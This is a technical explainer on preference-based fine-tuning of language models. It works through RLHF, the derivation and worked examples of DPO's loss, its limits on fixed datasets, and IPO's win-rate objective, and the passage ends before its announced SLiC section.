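# DPO, IPO and SLiC: training language models on fixed preference datasets, and the limits of doing so

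## Preference pairs, reference models and fixed datasets

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) are methods for training a large language model on comparisons between answers. Each uses recorded examples in which someone has marked one of two answers to the same question as better, and adjusts the model to favour that answer over the other. The model generates no new answers during training, which is the main difference from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022. In RLHF, the model keeps generating new answers during training and receives scores for them. Researchers have disagreed about how much these new answers matter since the simpler methods appeared.

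### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the response already exists, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a response, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

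π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the trajectory as the finished response.

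These products get very small. If the model gives each token in a 40-token response a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Numbers this small are awkward to compute with, so people use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log of 0.37 is about −1, so the response has a log-probability of about −40. A value this low doesn't mean the response is bad. A response twice as long, with equally predictable tokens, would have a log-probability of about −80 regardless of its quality.

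The useful information is usually in the difference between two log-probabilities. A response with a log-probability of −40 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one at −42. Because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, training cannot make one response more likely without making at least one other less likely.

Scoring a response is also much faster than writing one, which accounts for much of the practical appeal of recorded data. The model can process existing text in a single pass, which gives the probability of each token in it. Writing a response takes a separate pass for each token.

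### From demonstrations to comparisons

A pretrained model continues text, which may not mean answering the question it is given. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of those responses. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe it as the same computation as pretraining on a much smaller dataset, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts. Further training normally starts from the fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model πref, from which the trained policy should not move too far.

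Demonstrations contain no bad answers, and so no information about which of two passable answers is better. They are also laborious to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one. For these reasons, researchers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response yw and a dispreferred response yl (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing"; many papers write "chosen" and "rejected").

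The InstructGPT team collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in several of them. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent examples, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass over the data. The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore overstate how much independent information it contains.

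The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money they had only one person judge most comparisons. A second labeller would therefore have chosen differently about a quarter of the time.

Preference labels no longer come only from people. Developers can prompt another language model to pick the better response. Xiao and Zhu consider this cheap and fairly consistent, but better suited to well-defined tasks than to subtle questions of value. In mathematics, a program can check final answers against a key, and each pair then consists of a correct solution and an incorrect one.

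### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons that people make inconsistently, one needs some assumption about where the inconsistency comes from. The standard choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

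P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two responses have rewards of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the first response should win about 88 comparisons in 100. The difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins (here e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1). Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between the rewards for a prompt, not their absolute level, however many comparisons are collected.

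The assumption is convenient and fairly strong. It reduces everything that makes an answer better or worse to one number and treats careless clicks and sincere differences of values as the same kind of randomness. It also rules out cycles. If most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards could reproduce their choices.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses preference pairs in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, and they train it to minimise

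−log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl))

averaged over the dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred response 2 points ahead incurs a loss of about 0.13 on that pair, and one that puts it 2 points behind incurs about 2.13. The result is a stand-in for the labellers, and an imperfect one. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the people who had labelled their training data about 72% of the time, and those of people they had not learned from about 70% of the time. With labellers who agreed with each other only 73% of the time, there was not much room to do better.

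In the second stage, the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and over responses that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), the average over the policy's own responses of log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x). It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the two part ways. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Say the policy writes a response with a reward of 3, to which it gives a log-probability of −40 where the reference model gives −45. With β = 0.1, that response contributes 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 to the objective.

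The policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model because the reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference model's, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be accurate on others. Without the penalty, the policy can find text that scores highly but that no labeller would like. Rafailov and colleagues add that it may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

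Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so gradients cannot pass through it, and reinforcement learning is used instead. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises or lowers the probabilities of their tokens, keeping each update small.

All this requires four large networks, by Xiao and Zhu's count: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward a half-written response will go on to earn. The value model, or critic, has to be trained alongside the policy, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, single out the memory and computation it uses. Some later algorithms do without it. The policy must also keep writing responses throughout training, which is the slow operation.

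Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation. The reinforcement-learning stage took 60, about twelve times as much, though that figure includes computation on pretraining text the team mixed in. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. RLHF therefore took much more computation than supervised fine-tuning but far less than pretraining, and its computing cost alone was hardly prohibitive for a large laboratory. The bigger deterrent was probably the number of things that could go wrong. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure complex and often unstable, and the InstructGPT team used a reward model of 6 billion parameters partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable.

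DPO, IPO and SLiC skip the sampling, the critic and, in their simplest forms, the separate reward model. Whether this loses anything of value is a practical question as well as a theoretical one. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that if recorded data were shown to be enough, models could be aligned more simply.

### What a fixed dataset freezes

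A fixed preference dataset is a set of triples (x, yw, yl) in which four things stay as they were when training began.

- The prompts. Training covers the questions that somebody collected and no others.
- The responses. If the policy develops a new habit halfway through training, no example of that habit appears in the data.
- The labels. A mistaken judgement remains in place and counts again on every pass. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) builds this into its definition of offline learning, which excludes new human annotations during training and also any further use of a reward model.
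- The distribution that produced the responses. This is the behaviour distribution, written μ. It might be one model, a mixture of several, or a group of human writers.

The fourth item is distinct from the second because one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a developer samples ten times as many responses from the model that wrote the original ones. The responses change and the dataset grows, but μ stays the same, so an answer that this model would practically never write is still missing. Only a different source of responses would supply it.

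The behaviour distribution μ is also distinct from the reference model πref, although the same network often serves as both. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers sample both responses from the reference model and then have people label them. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. Its responses may come from models that the developer has never run, in which case μ and πref differ.

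RLHF also relies on a fixed dataset in its first stage, since the labels used to train the reward model do not change while the policy trains. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses, and the reward model scores them based on what it learned from those labels. In principle, developers can repeat the process by collecting human comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

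### Offline, off-policy and the steps between

Two pairs of terms from reinforcement learning are easy to confuse here. "Offline" and "online" describe whether the data stay fixed or keep arriving during training. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe whether the samples come from the current policy or from another source. Zhao and colleagues keep the two distinctions separate, and the case above shows why one should.

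Suppose a developer samples every response from the starting model, has people label the pairs, and then trains that same model on them. At the first step the data are on-policy, because the policy being trained generated them. They become less so with each update. Say a response had a log-probability of −40 at the start and the policy has since raised it to −37. The policy would now generate that response about twenty times as often as before, but its share of the dataset is unchanged. The data are now off-policy, although training has been offline throughout.

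A training run can also be online but somewhat off-policy, if the new responses it keeps collecting come from a slightly older version of the model. *BPO* (2024) makes this point and reserves the term "on-policy" for methods that use the current policy's samples throughout training. This excludes methods whose data are on-policy only at the first step, so it helps to specify whether "on-policy" describes a method or a batch of samples at a given moment.

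Training can be offline, online or somewhere in between, and a single number, s, can express where it falls. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep one copy of the model for writing responses and another for training, and after every s updates they overwrite the writing copy with the current weights. Training is online when s is 1, because each update uses responses from the current policy, and offline when s is infinite, because the writing copy is never overwritten. Values in between make training semi-online. They used 5, 10 and 100, and with s = 10 the writing copy is never more than nine updates behind.

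Refreshed responses need new labels, and people cannot label them as fast as the model writes them. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore automate the labelling. For everyday requests, a reward model scores a batch of responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair. For mathematics, a program checks the answers, and a random correct response is paired with a random incorrect one. A problem that the model always solves or never solves yields no pair and is skipped in that step. The prompts can still come from a fixed list, but the responses, their labels and the distribution behind them change during training.

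In some of these runs, the reference model stays frozen at the starting weights. In others, it is updated along with the copy of the model that writes the responses, so training penalizes straying from a more recent version of the policy.

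## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training loss

RLHF approaches its goal through many small updates to the policy. If the policy could be any distribution, a short formula, known in reinforcement learning for years, would give the best one without these updates. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. With the reward written in terms of the policy, comparisons between responses can train the policy directly.

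### The best policy for a known reward

Fix a prompt x and suppose the reward r is known. RLHF maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the log of exp(r/β). What remains is the log of π(y|x) divided by πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to 1. Its actual total is the partition function,

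Z(x) = Σ_y πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z is 2.79, and the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.1, it would put nearly all the probability on the third response.

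The formula cannot be used directly for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible responses of exactly 40 tokens.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with three responses, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and log Z is 1.03. Adding log Z to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

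Z(x) is still there and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is therefore the same for both and cancels:

P(yw preferred to yl) = σ(β log(π*(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)) − β log(π*(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)))

The right-hand side contains no reward and no partition function. The remaining step is ordinary statistics. One puts the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

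−log σ(βh), where h = log(π(yw|x)/π(yl|x)) − log(πref(yw|x)/πref(yl|x))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The number h is the relative margin. It measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the other one than the reference model does.

This is the loss RLHF uses to train a reward model, except that DPO replaces the separate network's output with the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)). The difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses is βh. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, which Rafailov and colleagues model with Plackett–Luce, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry.

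Each update needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. All four come from scoring responses already in the dataset. The two from the reference model never change, so software can compute them once, before training starts.

### The loss on a single pair

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response −38, so it is about 7.4 times as likely to generate the dispreferred one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so h = 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693, as it is for every pair. Now suppose that training changes the policy's log-probabilities to −41 for the preferred response and −43 for the dispreferred one.

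| | Reference model | Trained policy | Change | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −41 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Dispreferred response | −38 | −43 | −5 | −0.5 |

The policy now favours the preferred response by 2, whereas the reference model favoured the other response by 2, so h = 2 − (−2) = 4. With β = 0.1, βh is 0.4, σ(0.4) is about 0.60, and the loss has fallen to 0.513. The policy's implied probability that a person would choose the preferred response has risen from 50% to about 60%.

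The preferred response has still become about 2.7 times less likely. The loss fell because the dispreferred response became about 148 times less likely, and h depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

### The gradient and its weight

For one pair, a step of gradient descent changes the network's parameters in proportion to

β σ(−βh) × [∇ log π(yw|x) − ∇ log π(yl|x)]

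The bracketed term points towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the other. The factor σ(−βh) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the update. It is large when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly and small when the implicit reward orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. For the pair above, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.40 by the time h reaches 4. It would be 0.05 at h = 30 and 0.95 at h = −30.

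The reference model influences training only through the weight, because its log-probabilities are constants and contribute no gradient to the bracket. This restrains the policy much less directly than the KL penalty in RLHF, which applies to the policy's own responses.

Without the weight, training would keep pushing every pair equally hard, and the log-probability of a dispreferred response could fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones without a reference model. On Reddit posts, the resulting model's summaries consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated for several lines. The researchers left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

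The coefficient β determines how quickly the weight shrinks as h grows. The weight falls to 0.27 at h = 10 when β = 0.1, and at h = 2 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in RLHF.

If the dataset holds many judgements of the same pair, some will favour the second response and push h down. The upward and downward pushes balance when σ(βh) equals the share of people who chose the first response. For the pair above, h would settle near 4 if 60% of people preferred the first response. When every recorded judgement favours the same response, nothing pushes the other way, so there is no finite value at which h would settle. IPO addresses this problem.

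### Every class of rewards has a policy

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by writing rewards as log-ratios. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra amount contributes the same factor to the numerator of π* and to the partition function, and the factor cancels. DPO therefore needs to express only one reward from each class, and the log-ratio form can do this.

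"Direct Preference Optimization" proves that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, each class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. In the earlier example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The paper also proves that each class has only one reward of this form, because adding a constant to it would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1.

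The policy that the theorem guarantees exists may be any distribution over responses, including one that no practical network could represent.

### Where the pairs should come from

The algebra holds for any two responses, but in the paper's recipe the pairs should come from the reference model. This matters because a policy can fit pairs of very unlikely responses without much change in its behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −200 and training raises it to −190. The response is now about 22,000 times as probable, and h has moved by 10, but the policy will still almost never write it. Pairs sampled from the reference model contain text that the policy is likely to produce, at least at the start of training.

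For existing preference datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses as the reference model, πref, if it is available. If it isn't, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as both πref and the starting point for DPO. This brings πref closer to the unknown model that generated the responses.

The substitute is only partial, because this fine-tuning ignores the dispreferred responses, which came from the same source. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also shows that, with a reference model fine-tuned this way, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses must fall as DPO moves the policy away from the reference.

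### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Only the data for the first task exactly met the condition they had set.

In that task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned the model on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and ranked them with a sentiment classifier to get six preference pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs with different settings, covering DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and fine-tuning on only the preferred responses. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

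DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as the reward. Both methods optimized the same objective, and this version of PPO had access to the true reward, so PPO, as the team ran it, was falling short of the optimum.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Training started from a fine-tuned GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the preference data came from people comparing summaries by a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with ones written by people, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At high temperatures PPO's performance could drop to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the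 best of N responses from the fine-tuned model.

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred them in 54% when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but in 47% when they did not, which would have reversed the result. The main results used the instructions that asked for a concise summary. With those instructions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 65%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

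For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. The responses came from an unknown language model, so they first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses to serve as the reference model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses in the test set, and it matched or beat picking the best of 128 samples. They also tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform the untuned Pythia, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

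They had barely tuned β, so the results may understate what DPO could do. Still, the comparisons with PPO used particular implementations and small models, and they listed scaling, over-optimisation and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as open questions.

### What "equivalent to RLHF" asserts

DPO and RLHF are equivalent at their optima. If the reward model can represent any reward, the policy can represent any distribution, and both methods train to completion on the same comparisons, then the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the RLHF objective under the fitted reward. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. An appendix to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the two policies still coincide when annotators have different preferences. If fitting a single reward misrepresents such a group, both methods make the same mistake.

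Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the shared optimum as a ratio. If a fraction α of people prefer yw, then

π*(yw|x)/π*(yl|x) = πref(yw|x)/πref(yl|x) × (α/(1−α))^(1/β)

For the pair at −40 and −38, the reference ratio is 0.135. If 60% of people prefer the first response and β is 0.1, the second factor is about 58, and the optimal policy makes the preferred response nearly eight times as likely as the other. If only 51% prefer it, the factor is about 1.5, and the optimal policy still makes the dispreferred response five times as likely as the preferred one.

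Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use cases like the second to argue that the equivalence fails whenever the RLHF optimum ranks the dispreferred response higher. That seems too strong, because the derivation assumes nothing about which response the optimal policy ranks first. With enough labels from the 51% case, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 0.4, which is also the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can produce the same ranking, which they describe in that case as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. They are right to warn, however, that the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to give the dispreferred response the higher probability.

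Chen and colleagues calculate when the ranking changes. For the running pair, it changes at h = 2, where the loss is 0.598. While the loss is between 0.693 and 0.598, it has fallen from its starting value but the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. The more strongly the reference model favours the wrong response, the lower the loss must go before the ranking changes, and every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly had changed order by the time validation loss was lowest. The running pair is unusual because its order did change.

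Trained models were also far from the theoretical optimum. Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response the higher probability in 42% of pairs, against typically 99% for an ideal optimiser. Longer responses have lower probabilities, which distorts this measure, but correcting for length raised the figure only to 54%, against 98% for the ideal. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did about as badly, so the shortfall is not specific to DPO. Theorems about the optimum are therefore a weak guide to models this far from it.

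DPO can also differ from two-stage RLHF because real networks cannot represent every distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO can fit the preference for A over C only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of B, the best response. With β = 10, θ rises to about 0.1, the probability of B falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Two-stage RLHF with unlimited data would learn all three rewards and then lower θ.

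The example has one parameter and a heavily skewed dataset, and the general analysis behind it assumes that β is large, but the mechanism applies more broadly. When no available policy fits all the comparisons, DPO produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data, even if every label is accurate.

Limited capacity can also favour DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy can express the optimum but the reward model is too weak to express the true reward. In the reverse case, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. The reward model and the policy can differ greatly in capacity, as they did for InstructGPT.

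Shi and colleagues find a case where RLHF beats DPO when data is limited, even though both networks are adequate. If only k of d features affect the reward, reward learning can exploit that sparsity, and its error shrinks roughly as (k log d)/n for n samples. DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With ten relevant features among 10,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. They built the task to have this structure, and it is unknown how closely human preferences resemble it.

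The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and it also behaves differently from a separate reward model on new text. In one example in *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues changed a summary to give the wrong salary and job level. The DPO-trained model gave the wrong words low implicit rewards, while the rewards for the other words stayed about the same, even though its training labels had covered only whole summaries.

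This sensitivity to particular words can be a weakness. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the dispreferred ones disagreed. Both kinds learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, far worse than guessing.

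Their explanation starts with how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, where paraphrases tend to be close together. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Making one opening word more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including words that mean the same thing.

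They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. On a graph problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the implicit models identified the correct answer in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate any correct answers.

The disadvantage was smaller with ordinary chat data. Implicit reward models did worse on paraphrased and translated responses but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.4 on average, while explicit models of similar size scored up to 70.0. Those models had different training data, so the experiments by Razin and colleagues are better evidence that the form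 of the reward matters. The experiments and the benchmark both measure how well a model scores text it is given, not the quality of what a DPO-trained policy writes.

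## How IPO gives every pair a finite target

DPO has no finite target for the relative margin h when every label for a pair favours the same response. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes DPO prone to overfitting. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the same data and h but trains h towards a fixed value of 1/(2τ). The coefficient τ, like β in DPO, controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model.

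### The case against DPO

The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose y over y′ every time, the model needs σ(r(y) − r(y′)) to equal 1, which requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. For any rewards, the best policy satisfies

π*(y′)/π*(y) = πref(y′)/πref(y) × exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))/β)

If the gap is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every positive β. The optimal policy therefore never generates y′, no matter how strongly β penalizes divergence from the reference model or how often the reference model generates y′.

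Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples of them often look that way. If 80% of people would prefer y to y′, three independent labels will all favour y about 51% of the time. A single label always looks unanimous, and it will favour y′ about one time in five. Single labels are common. The InstructGPT team, for example, had only one person judge most comparisons.

With many labels per pair, β limits how large h becomes. If 80% of the labels favour y, DPO settles at h = 13.9 when β = 0.1 and at h = 1.4 when β = 1. With one label, neither value of β limits h. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a dataset has two responses and one label for each prompt, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model.

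### Underfitted rewards and early stopping

RLHF fits its reward model to the same comparisons, so a perfect fit would also produce infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice, partly because developers regularise them. If the reward model scores y only 5 points above y′, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y against y′ by 148 when β = 1, and by 1.6 when β = 10. The KL penalty can restrain the policy because the reward is finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

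This explanation is plausible, but the paper has no measurements to support it. Reward models can also overfit, as the InstructGPT team found, so RLHF is protected only if developers train the reward model carefully.

Azar and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's users have a similar remedy, which is to stop training early. Training also slows by itself, because the weight on a pair shrinks as h grows, and an infinite margin would take infinitely long to reach. A model trained for one pass over its data may stay close to the reference model, even though fully minimizing the loss would move it away.

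However, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that early stopping can give DPO and RLHF different optima, because stopping after one pass limits the search to policies that training can reach in that many updates. In a small test in the paper, the two methods produced practically identical policies without a weight-decay penalty. When the same penalty was added to both objectives, the policies differed more as it grew stronger.

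How far a DPO-trained policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as β. Results about the minimum of the loss, including the overfitting argument, describe only where training is heading. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* instead analyses DPO, IPO and related losses after a finite number of steps, which Im and Li consider closer to how people train language models.

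### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a general objective called ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi). For a given prompt, it looks for the policy that maximises

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ × KL(π ‖ πref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the behaviour distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Different choices of Ψ give different methods.

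Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), gives RLHF and DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives the RLHF reward, r(y), minus a constant. The log-odds have no upper limit, and small gains near certainty raise them a lot. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.3%.

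IPO chooses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The reward for a response becomes its win rate w(y), the chance that a person would prefer it to a random response from μ. A 10-point improvement is now worth the same anywhere on the scale, and no reward can exceed 1. The formula for the best policy works as before:

π*(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(w(y)/τ)

Comparing two responses gives the relative margin at the optimum:

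h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ

Win rates differ by at most 1, so no margin can exceed 1/τ, even if every preference is certain. A large τ again keeps the policy near the reference model.

Win rates are defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, even when preferences form a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and μ gives each the same probability, all three have a win rate of 50% and IPO leaves the reference model unchanged.

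IPO's objective depends on which responses a given response is compared with. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. If μ produces them equally often, the win rates of A and B are 0.83 and 0.50, counting a comparison between identical responses as a tie. If μ produces C 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the win rates are 0.95 and 0.85. The gap, which is also the margin IPO aims for at τ = 1, shrinks from 0.33 to 0.10 even though the preferences are the same. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO's ideal policy does not depend on μ, provided that μ covers all the responses. For IPO, the behaviour distribution μ helps define the objective as well as supplying the data, so fresh samples can change what IPO optimises. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) link this case to a game-theoretic algorithm called Nash Mirror Descent.

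### From win rates to a squared error

If the win rates were known, training could find the best policy by minimising the squared difference between h and (w(y) − w(y′))/τ over all pairs. But a dataset contains only individual labels, and estimating win rates would bring back the separate reward model that IPO is meant to avoid.

Azar and colleagues show that the labels are enough. Let I be 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if they preferred y′. They replace the unknown quantity with I/τ and minimise the average of

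(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²

The substitution works over the whole distribution, even though for any one pair I averages to the chance that y beats y′, which is generally different from the gap in their win rates. It works because h is a difference between a term for y and a term for y′. When the loss averages over all opponents, each response's term is multiplied by the average of its labels, which is its win rate, so the two losses differ only by a constant. The proof needs both responses in a pair to be independent draws from μ.

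Each recorded pair provides two examples. In the order (yw, yl), the label is 1, and in the reverse order it is 0. Reversing the order also changes the sign of h, which makes no difference once it is squared. The average loss for the two examples is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. The IPO loss for one pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

The pair from the previous section has log-probabilities of −40 and −38 under the reference model and −41 and −43 after some training. With τ = 0.1, the target is h = 5. The loss starts at 25 and falls to 1 when h reaches 4. If h overshot to 6, the loss would be 1 again and the gradient would lower h, which the DPO gradient never does for a pair with one label. At the target, the policy makes the preferred response about 20 times as likely as the other.

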